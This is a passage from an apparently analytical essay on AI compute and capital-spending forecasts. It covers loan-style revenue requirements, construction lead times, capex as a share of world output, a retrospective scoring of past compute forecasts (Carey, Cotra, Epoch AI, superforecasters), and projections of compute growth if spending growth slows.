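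For the whole industry, the formula for a loan with equal annual payments gives a rough idea of the revenue required:

**annual payment = investment × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)**

Here *r* is the return investors want and *n* is the number of years the equipment lasts. Suppose 65% of $1 trillion in capex pays for equipment that lasts five years and 35% for buildings that last 20. To earn a 10% return, investors need about $213 billion a year while the equipment lasts. If companies spend $1 trillion every year, the payments overlap and reach $1.06 trillion a year after five years, not counting electricity and staff.

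The research publication Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI market (products that create text, images or code) brings in almost $200 billion a year. That revenue would pass $1.06 trillion in about a year and a half if it tripled every year, or in four years if it grew 50% a year. Generative AI doesn't have to repay all capex, because some of that spending also improves advertising and ordinary cloud services.

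Cloud revenue is growing more slowly than cloud providers' capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, sales rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud division, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, 王 reports. Their combined sales rose by about 56%, to $110 billion, while the three companies' capital spending rose by about 85%, by Fitzgerald's figures. Part of that revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay some of their bills with investors' money. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told reporters that investors had made "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", according to TradingPedia.

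### Longer lead times

Even investors who expect high returns may not want to commit all the money at once. Epoch AI argues that larger projects take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to see whether they pay off. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's investment adds about a year to this lead time:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
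|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of compute wants 1,000 times as much. Building it all at once would cost about $10 trillion, and almost all of that could be lost if demand fell short. If the developer first expands tenfold, it risks $90 billion before it learns whether customers will pay, and it can then decide whether to expand again.

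If investors wait for the result of each tenfold step before starting the next, the lead time sets the growth rate:

**annual growth factor = 10^(1 / lead time in years)**

With a lead time of one year, spending can grow tenfold each year. With two years, it can grow by a factor of 3.2 a year, with three years by 2.2, and with four and a half years by 1.7. Growth therefore slows as projects get larger and their lead times lengthen, even if every step is profitable.

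Epoch AI applied its estimate to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. Epoch AI was unsure how much lead times would grow. Its best guess is an extra year for each tenfold increase in scale, but elsewhere in the same article it treats eight months as the estimate and four as possible.

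Developers can shorten some of these delays. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take up to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, or use better AI tests to estimate returns before customers do. Developers can also keep enlarging training runs for a year or two by assigning more of their existing chips to them.

Spending growth has not yet slowed, although Epoch AI expected it to. OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, compared with an earlier growth factor of 2.2. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow this quickly partly because they rented capacity that other companies had already built. They have also signed contracts long before knowing how much revenue the new capacity will earn.

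Still, some investors are proceeding in steps. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo.

### How quickly developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20%, and their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and approaches 80% within five. If Google, Meta and xAI expand as quickly, the five developers run out of spare capacity sooner.

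For developers to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its capex each year, even with cheaper chips. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the extra 10 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion to build, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

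### The share of the economy

Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output or about 3% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI. As a share of US GDP, this already exceeds the peaks of the Manhattan Project (0.4%) and the Apollo programme (about 0.8%). The comparison with US GDP somewhat overstates the burden on the American economy, because companies spend part of the money abroad.

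The government projects are an imperfect guide to the limit on AI spending. Congress paid for them without expecting a profit, so political support determined their size. AI investors can spend more than any government would, but only while they expect to earn the money back.

Railways and telecoms networks are closer parallels because private investors paid for much of their construction. Many lost money when demand grew more slowly than they hoped, yet the tracks and cables remained useful for decades. AI chips don't last as long, so an owner who builds too early can't wait a decade for customers. If hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, less than a fifth remains after five years.

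If AI capex grows by 70% a year and world output by 5% in nominal dollars, capex as a share of output rises by a factor of 1.70 / 1.05, or 1.62, each year. Starting from 1%, it reaches 5% after:

**ln 5 / ln 1.62 = 3.3 years**

Capex would reach 5% in early 2030 and 10% in the autumn of 2031, 4.8 years after the end of 2026. If it instead grew by 37% a year, the rate implied by the four largest hyperscalers spending a trillion dollars in 2027, it would take 6.0 years to reach 5% and 8.7 years to reach 10%.

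Neither percentage is a fixed limit. But the world invests only about a quarter of its output, including what it spends on building homes, roads and factories. AI spending at 10% of output would take up two-fifths of that investment. Builders, electricians and power equipment would become much more expensive well before then, so part of any further spending would go to higher prices instead of more compute.

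### Could AI raise the ceiling?

The best argument for a higher ceiling is that AI could make the economy grow much faster. If AI systems could do most of the work that people do, adding chips would be like adding workers. Output would rise with investment, and companies could afford to put a larger share of it into compute. Calculating the ceiling from an economy that grows by 5% a year means assuming that this won't happen.

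On these assumptions, an economic model called GATE implies that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI today, more than a fifth of world output. Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious, because returns are uncertain and the model doesn't explicitly include the time needed to build factories and data centres.

Faster economic growth alone would not delay the ceiling by much. With AI capex still growing by 70% a year from 1% of output, the delays are:

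| Annual growth of world output | Years until capex is 5% of output | Years until capex is 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 8.6 |

Economic growth of 20% a year would be extraordinary, yet it would extend the trend by less than two years. AI could extend it further if it also led people to spend a much larger share of their income on compute. With 20% growth and a ceiling of 10% instead of 5%, capex could grow at its current rate for 6.6 years instead of 3.3. The faster economic growth would also have to begin within the next few years, before a lack of money slowed spending.

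AI revenue would show early signs of such a change. You and Bye note that frontier AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling annually. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but each further year of tripling would make an ordinary slowdown less likely. To stay on that path, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would have to rise from $105 billion in August 2026 to about $315 billion a year later. Such growth would be stronger evidence if much of it came from work other than coding, and from customers who don't depend on AI investors for their money.

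The hyperscalers' operating cash flow grew by 29% in the first nine months of 2026, faster than the earlier trend of 23%. If that growth accelerated towards 70%, they could again pay for rising capex from their own cash flow.

Neither result would prove that the whole economy was growing faster, since AI companies could be taking sales from other businesses. Proof would require a clear rise in inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, especially in industries that use AI heavily. Statisticians count the construction of data centres as output, so an investment boom raises GDP even if the finished data centres earn nothing. Generative AI revenue is still less than 0.2% of world output. Even if it doubled in a year and replaced no other sales, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth.

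## Have separate forecasts been more accurate?

Separate forecasts have avoided the very large errors that came from extending the 2018 doubling time, but over three to five years they have not clearly beaten a simple extension of recent compute growth. Carey was right that the fast trend would end, but it ended while spending was still far below his limit. The forecast from Cotra's original inputs came close to the largest known training run of 2025, partly because her errors cancelled out. The 2022 hybrid projection by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla was too low by a factor of about six for the same run.

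### Carey's limit

In July 2018, Carey estimated that OpenAI's trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years. The earliest of his limits was an experiment costing $20 billion, which the trend would reach after about 3.7 years. By then, training compute would have grown about 7,000-fold to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest model that Epoch AI lists for that date, Google's PaLM of April 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about 1/450 of Carey's figure. Even Grok 4, more than three years later, took less than half of Carey's figure. The trend therefore ended within his limit, and probably before he wrote.

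Epoch AI dates the slowdown at the frontier to about January 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Its list of individual models supports an early date. From AlexNet in September 2012 to GNMT, a Google translation system, in September 2016, the largest training run grew 14,000-fold, doubling every 3.5 months. The next record came in May 2018 and was only 1.3 times as large. From GNMT to GPT-3 in May 2020, the doubling time was almost eight months.

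This sequence depends on a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero than the one OpenAI and Carey used. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate, without explaining the difference. But the higher figure also implies that the trend ended early. If AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, the record had not doubled when GPT-3 appeared 31 months later.

Money was not the limit at that point, since AlphaGo Zero's $10 million was 1/2,000 of Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company. *Transformative AI and Compute* puts the final run of AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, at roughly $1 million. Even GPT-4's roughly $40 million was 1/500 of the ceiling.

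Carey was thus right about the end of the trend but wrong about what caused it. Disappointing research, which he said could end the trend sooner, doesn't explain it either, since developers kept spending more. If the cause was the need for large dedicated clusters, as Epoch AI tentatively suggests, the limit was on how fast spending could grow rather than on its total size.

An upper limit is also an easy forecast to get right. Carey's forecast would have been correct if the trend had ended in 2018, 2020 or 2022, so its success is little evidence that he could have predicted compute in any of those years.

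### Cotra's spending forecast

Cotra made a more specific forecast. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a follow-up to Hadshar's comparison, she expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025.

The early values were higher than the costs of the models that developers disclosed. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, less than a quarter of her figure. The same post puts GPT-4 at about $50 million in 2022, below what she had expected a year earlier.

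Cotra argued that unreleased models probably cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive public ones. Multiplying GPT-3's cost by two to eight gives $9 million to $37 million, which includes her figure of $20 million. The argument could be correct, but outsiders can't check it, and someone could use it to defend almost any forecast that was a few times too high.

By 2025, the gap was smaller. At the rental price and utilisation assumed earlier, Grok 4 cost $410 million with 8-bit numbers or $820 million with 16-bit ones. Cotra's estimate of $1 billion was 1.2 to 2.4 times too high, and her more cautious estimate of $300 million was 1.4 to 2.7 times too low. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* used their midpoint, $650 million, which it called somewhat arbitrary. This was a very good guess, since it lies between the two cost figures for Grok 4.

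Extrapolating past spending growth would have been slightly less accurate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and 2022. Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives a cost of roughly $1.5 billion by July 2025, which is 1.8 to 3.6 times the estimated cost of Grok 4.

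All these comparisons depend on the month chosen. On 1 January 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was still Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, with 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same prices, that run would have cost $41 million to $82 million, and Cotra's $1 billion would have been 12 to 24 times too high. By July, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had raised the record tenfold.

### Cotra's hardware forecast and later revisions

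Cotra's 2022 corrections raised her hardware forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Undoing the corrections implies that her original forecast was about 2.8 to 6.3 × 10¹⁷.

Whether the revision improved the forecast depends on how computation per dollar is measured. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* used Epoch AI's estimate for the best-value GPU, 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and extended it to about 6.0 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. On that measure, the revised figure was only 1.6 times too low. But an H100 rented at $1.95 an hour would perform 3.7 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per dollar only if it always ran at full speed. At one-third utilisation, it would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁸, or 0.6 × 10¹⁸ with 16-bit numbers. Measured against useful work on rented chips, the revised figure was three to six times too high, while the original was between correct and four times too low.

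Multiplying spending by compute per dollar gives the training compute that Cotra's inputs implied for 2025:

| Cotra's inputs | Implied training compute | Divided by Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion and the original hardware forecast | 2.8 to 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| $1 billion and the 2022 hardware forecast | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.6 |
| $300 million and the 2022 hardware forecast | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.3 |

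The original inputs therefore gave a better result than the corrected ones. The spending estimate was too high and the estimate of compute per dollar was too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Correcting only the hardware estimate left the spending error without that offset. Cotra also lowered her probability of a $1 billion run by 2025, which moved her forecast in the right direction.

The table can't show precisely how much each input contributed to the error, because the cost of Grok 4 is an estimate based on an assumed rental price. If xAI paid less per chip-hour than assumed, Cotra's spending forecast was less accurate than the table shows, and her revised hardware forecast was more accurate.

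Her forecast of growth in compute, however, appears to have been too low. She expected spending to rise from $20 million to $1 billion in five years, which is a factor of 2.2 a year. With compute per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, compute would grow by a factor of 2.9 a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 report card by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, which puts the actual factor at 3.6. Over five years, that difference would make a forecast three times too low, but Cotra's starting level of spending was more than four times that of GPT-3, which would offset the slower growth.

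The same essay attributes part of the slower growth to the missing term for longer training runs. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that multiplies the value of a company's chips by their price-performance. It applies less clearly to Cotra, who forecast the cost of the final run. That cost already includes the run's length, since a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much.

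Cotra's error on algorithmic progress was much larger. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, compared with 200% in Crox's figures. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. The error affects her dates for transformative AI but not the number of FLOP in a training run.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, made those dates earlier, giving a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on shorter tasks, and the surprising speed of AI progress. The earlier dates therefore don't mean that she had found her spending forecast too low.

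### The superforecasters' inputs

The superforecasters' predictions of the separate inputs were much less accurate. Their median forecast of training cost for the end of 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had already exceeded that when it finished training in 2022.

The longer-range forecast was less accurate. According to a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, the median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, and the high end of the range was $250 million. Grok 4 probably cost four to eight times that median, five years before 2030.

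Another commenter noted that the forecasts predated ChatGPT and any serious information about GPT-4. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it for compute. A forecaster who asked how much money developers could raise, as Cotra did, had reason to expect far more than $100 million. Splitting compute into two inputs did not stop the superforecasters from extending one of them too cautiously.

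### Why the 2022 projection was too low

Epoch AI's 2022 projection for the largest training run of 2025 had a median of 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a range of 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's training used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was 6.3 times the median and 3.6 times the top of the range.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their results "projections, not predictions", but the risk they stressed was that Moore's law would break down, which would have made the projections too high. By 2025, the projections were too low.

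The built-in slowdown had little effect by 2025. With a reversion date of 2030, the formula lengthens the doubling time only from 6 months in 2022 to 6.5 months in 2025. Taken literally, it applies the 2025 rate to all three years, which gives 5.5 doublings instead of 6. The slowdown therefore lowers the result by a factor of at most about 1.4.

The formula also measures time from 2022, so its value for 2025 appears to refer to the start of the year. Another six months of growth by July would have about doubled it. What remains is faster growth than the researchers assumed:

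| Reason for the gap | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Built-in slowdown | 1.4 |
| Grok 4 appeared about six months into 2025 | 2.1 |
| Compute doubled faster than every six months | 2.2 |
| Total, before rounding | 6.3 |

Data on individual models confirm the faster growth. Between PaLM in April 2022 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew 200-fold, doubling every 5.1 months. A difference of less than a month in the doubling time leads to a twofold difference in compute after three years.

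On 1 January 2025, the projection would have looked accurate, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra inside the range and somewhat below the median. Seven weeks later, Grok 3 was 4.4 times the median. The simulations varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown, but each path was smooth. Actual records can stand for more than a year and then rise sevenfold at once, so a range for the largest model in a given year needs to allow for such jumps.

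Errors in estimating the outcome could also explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives its compute figures 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on how much the developer has disclosed. GPT-4 is in the least certain group. If the estimate for Grok 4 is within a factor of 3, the model took at least 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still above the projected range. If it is only within a factor of 10, the minimum falls to 5.0 × 10²⁵, below the median. However, Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶) and GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶) are also above the range, so all three would have to be too high for the projection to be right.

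The projection has no separate terms for spending and hardware, so it can't show which grew faster than expected. Its argument about a spending ceiling also remains untested, because most of the ceiling's effect comes after 2025. The median for 2030 is 94 times Grok 4's training compute. Compute would need to double only every 8.2 months from July 2025 to reach it, but the projection could still turn out too high if growth is slower than that.

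### Accuracy over three years and over ten

Direct extrapolation has worked reasonably well over about three years when the starting trend was recent. Epoch AI found that fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have given 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 was released and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Gemini 1.0 Ultra was released, both within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimates for those models. But this test is retrospective, since the researchers already knew how large the models were when they chose the growth rate.

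A fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, the slower rate predicts 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4 and the faster one 6.8 × 10²⁵, compared with an actual figure of about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Both forecasts are within a factor of about three. For Grok 4, the slower rate's forecast is four times too low and the faster rate's is 12 times too high.

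The next table puts these results beside the other forecasts. Years count from publication or from the end of the data, and a ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too high:

| Forecast | Method | Years ahead | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, to GPT-3 | Direct | 2 | 5.5 |
| Notable models before GPT-3, to GPT-4 | Direct | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Frontier models before GPT-3, to GPT-4 | Direct | 2.8 | 3.2 |
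| Epoch AI's 2022 projection, to Grok 4 | Hybrid | 3 | 0.16 |
| Cotra's $1 billion and 2022 hardware forecast, to Grok 4 | Separate | 3 | 7.6 |
| Cotra's original inputs, to Grok 4 | Separate | 5 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Notable models before GPT-3, to Grok 4 | Direct | 5 | 0.24 |
| Frontier models before GPT-3, to Grok 4 | Direct | 5 | 12 |
| OpenAI's trend, to Grok 4 | Direct | 7 | about 1,000 |

These cases are too few to rank the methods. Only Cotra and the superforecasters forecast both inputs, and one did far better than the other. Most of the longer comparisons also depend on Grok 4. If xAI had released Grok 3 and Grok 4 a year later, Cotra's original inputs would look much too high and the 2022 projection would look fairly accurate. The choice of growth rate mattered at least as much as the method.

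Nobody can yet compare the methods over ten years using published forecasts. Carey's is just over eight years old and sets only an upper limit, and Cotra's is six. Epoch AI's list does allow a rough test of direct extrapolation over almost ten years. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind's Go program of October 2015, the largest run grew by a factor of 9.3 a year. Extending that rate from AlphaGo Fan gives the following results:

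| Outcome | Years ahead | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4.7 | 40 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.5 | 300 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 9.8 | 2,200 |

The test uses only two models to set the growth rate, and other choices would give different errors. A forecaster in 2015 who instead expected compute to double every two years, in line with Moore's law, would have underestimated 2025 compute by a factor of about 45,000.

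A spending ceiling would have corrected much of the first error. The extended trend reaches 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP in July 2025, which would cost about $900 billion even at the lower, 8-bit price assumed for Grok 4. Applying Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private company reduces the forecast to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still almost 50 times too high, because developers were spending far less than they could have raised. A closer forecast would also have required predicting how fast spending would rise towards the ceiling. A ceiling would not have corrected the forecast based on Moore's law.

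## What happens to compute growth when spending growth slows?

If spending on AI chips stopped growing, the world's compute would keep growing, because companies would still buy new and better chips every year. The capacity they added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, roughly 40% to 50% a year instead of the recent 150%. Growth in the total stock would slow more gradually. The largest training runs could keep growing at their old pace for a while if developers used a larger share of the world's chips for them.

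### The stock keeps growing

Chip designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which brought the stock to about 20 million. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, their average rate since 2024 according to Epoch AI, designers will sell another 32.5 million and the stock will reach 52.5 million. Suppose that spending then stays flat, price-performance improves by 49% a year and owners retire no chips:

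| Year | Additions (millions) | Stock at year end (millions) | Growth factor of additions | Growth factor of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2027 | 48.4 | 100.9 | 1.49 | 1.9 |
| 2028 | 72.2 | 173.1 | 1.49 | 1.7 |
| 2029 | 107.5 | 280.6 | 1.49 | 1.6 |

The stock's growth slows gradually because one year's additions are so large compared with everything sold before. In 2027, buyers would add 48.4 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 52.5 million, so the stock would grow by a factor of 1 + 48.4 / 52.5, or 1.92. As the stock gets larger, each year's additions become smaller relative to it, and its annual growth factor approaches 1.49.

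Slower hardware progress changes these figures little at first. If price-performance improves by 40% a year, which is the more suitable rate for 8-bit work, the stock grows by factors of 1.87, 1.65 and 1.55. If chips stop improving, the factors are 1.62, 1.38 and 1.28. If spending fell by half in 2027 but price-performance still improved by 49%, the stock would grow by 46% that year.

Retiring old chips also matters little in the first few years. When new chips arrive this quickly, old ones soon become a small part of the total. According to Epoch AI, about four years after a generation of Nvidia chips appears, that generation and all earlier ones provide less than half of Nvidia's cumulative compute. If owners scrapped every chip after five years, they would have removed about seven million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, or 2.5% of the stock. Retirements would matter more in the early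 2030s, when the much larger purchases of 2025 and 2026 turned five.

### Developers can take a larger share of the world's compute

A frontier developer's compute can grow faster than the world's stock as long as its share of the stock rises. If the developer's compute grows by a factor *d* each year and the world's by *w*, the share grows by *d* / *w*. The time until it reaches some limit is:

**years = ln(limit / current share) / ln(*d* / *w*)**

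In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. At that rate, it would reach 100% after 5.6 years.

The example assumes that the rest of the industry keeps expanding quickly. If it doesn't, the two developers run out of room much sooner:

| Growth of the world's stock | Share after one year | Share after two years | Years until 100% |
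|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 27% | 36% | 5.6 |
| 2.5 a year | 32% | 51% | 3.4 |
| 1.9, then 1.7 (flat spending) | 42% | 97% | about 2 |

A rising share can therefore delay a slowdown for several years if world spending slows gently, but for at most two years if world spending stops growing. A share close to 100% is also unrealistic, because Google, Meta and many smaller companies need chips for their own models and products.

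Counting more frontier developers leaves less room. Epoch AI estimates what five of them used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
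| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's working compute if chips take one quarter to come online, or 51% if they take two. If all five developers quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would need all of the world's compute after 3.3 years starting from 38%, or 2.3 years starting from 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could account for up to another 5% of the world's compute.

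Some of the recent compute growth at individual companies has come from other frontier developers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. The deal did not increase the five developers' combined compute.

OpenAI's plans already suggest somewhat slower growth. If the company reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2025, down from about 3 in each of the two years before. Most of that slowdown would come in 2027. Outside forecasts put OpenAI at five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, so reaching 12 would mean growing by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4 the following year.

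Once the developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI does not expect a "wall" at that point, because the total would still grow, chips would improve, and companies could train new models with the compute they already had.

### Training runs can use more chips and last longer

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers can also assign a larger share of their chips to training for a year or two, so that training compute grows fivefold a year while total compute grows only 2.2-fold.

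At those rates, the run's share of chips has to grow 2.3-fold a year. A run that starts with 10% of a developer's research compute would need 52% after two years. Researchers would then have far fewer chips for experiments, so training a larger model now could slow later progress in algorithms.

Developers have also made their runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year in Epoch AI's data on 38 leading language models.

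There is an economic limit to this growth. A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can start training early, or wait for better chips and algorithms and run for less time. Let *r* be the combined logarithmic rate at which chips and algorithms improve. A run that starts *L* years before the release date achieves an amount of effective training proportional to:

***L* × e^(−*rL*)**

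A longer run raises the first term but lowers the second, because the developer must use older technology. The product is largest when *L* = 1 / *r*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. The natural logarithms are 1.10 and 0.30, so *r* is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

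If runs keep getting longer at the same rate, they will reach this limit in May 2027. At the end of 2026, longer runs could therefore add only about 15% more training compute. But the date is very uncertain (the interval is August 2025 to September 2029), so developers may already have reached the limit or may have almost three years left. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed runs of two to nine months, the longest of which were already close to the limit.

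A general slowdown would raise the limit on the length of training runs. If algorithms improved twofold a year instead of threefold, developers would lose less by starting early, and the best run length would rise to 12 months. This would increase training compute by about 40%, equal to one more year of growth at the old rate.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but its growth rates imply only 21%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts total growth at 4.8-fold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, and the logarithm of 1.4 is 21% of the logarithm of 4.8. The same analysis estimates that compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted exactly one year, which is close to the 3.4 obtained by dividing 4.8 by 1.4.

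If training runs stopped getting longer, the doubling time of training compute would rise from 5.3 months to about 7, even if spending growth didn't slow. Developers could avoid this by buying or renting more chips, but then their spending would have to grow even faster.

### Three projections for the next five years

Annual additions depend directly on that year's spending, so a slowdown affects them sooner than it affects the stock. Three simple projections, all starting from the same year of additions, show how much the results can differ after five years.

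A direct extrapolation keeps the recent growth factor of 2.5, a doubling time of about nine months:

**2.5⁵ = 98**

A separate forecast might assume that spending grows by 70% for two more years and then by 5% a year, in line with the economy, while price-performance keeps improving by 49%:

**(1.70² × 1.05³) × 1.49⁵ = 3.35 × 7.34 = 25**

If spending stays flat from the start, only price-performance contributes:

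**1 × 1.49⁵ = 7.3**

The stock grows more than annual additions in the two slower cases, because the first years' purchases are large compared with what companies already own:

| Projection | Spending after five years | Annual additions | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 13 times today's | 98 times | 98 times |
| Two more years of fast spending growth | 3.3 times | 25 times | 37 times |
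| Flat spending | the same | 7 times | 13 times |

AI capital spending is now close to $1 trillion a year. As the spending column shows, the direct extrapolation requires it to reach about $13 trillion a year in five years, or roughly a tenth of world output. The middle projection requires $3.3 trillion a year, less than 3% of output.

The first two projections would be almost the same for two years, after which additions would have grown 6.3-fold in one and 6.4-fold in the other. They would diverge in the third year, when additions would reach 16 times today's level in the direct extrapolation and 10 times in the middle projection. Accurate forecasts up to 2028 would therefore be little evidence that the doubling time will still hold in 2031.

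The results also depend on price-performance:

| Improvement in price-performance | Spending grows 70% for five years | 70% for two years, then 5% | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 104 | 25 | 7.3 |
| 40% a year | 76 | 18 | 5.4 |
| 30% a year | 53 | 12 | 3.7 |

The figure of 104 is slightly higher than 98 because 1.70 × 1.49 is a little more than 2.5. If the spending figures are in nominal dollars, the matching price-performance growth rate is 45%, and the middle projection falls from 25 to 21.

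How long spending keeps growing fast matters about as much as how fast hardware improves. If price-performance improves 49% a year, compute additions grow 15-fold when spending growth slows from 70% to 5% a year after one year, and 40-fold when it slows after three. Each extra year of 70% growth instead of 5% multiplies the result by 1.70 / 1.05, or about 1.6.

Spending growth could also slow gradually. If it halved every year, from 70% to 35% and eventually about 4%, additions would grow 22-fold, close to the middle projection. If spending instead crashed, rising by 70% for two years, falling by half in the third and then growing by 5% a year, additions would grow only 12-fold.

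These cases assume that price-performance does not depend on spending. If its annual improvement fell from 49% to 20% when spending slowed, compute additions in the middle projection would grow 13-fold instead of 25-fold.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, applied similar reasoning to the largest training systems. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compared systems built two years apart, using their speed with 16-bit numbers:

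| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend continues | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

The speed of these systems grew about 160-fold in four years, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Their cost grew by a factor of 2.35 a year between 2024 and 2026. Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible". At the same rate of cost growth, a system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thought companies could not pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

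Once funding stopped rising, the largest systems would get faster only as price-performance improved, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The doubling time would lengthen from 6.6 months to just over two years. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold gain would take 22 years, until 2050.

Funding the 2028 system looks less difficult now than it did in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $140 billion would pay for 3.7 gigawatts, and OpenAI expects to have about three times that much capacity in 2027. However, a company's total capacity is spread over many sites and used for serving customers as well as training. It is also still unknown whether AI revenue will keep growing fast enough to support a $770 billion system. If it does, Nesov's argument does not imply a slowdown in 2028.

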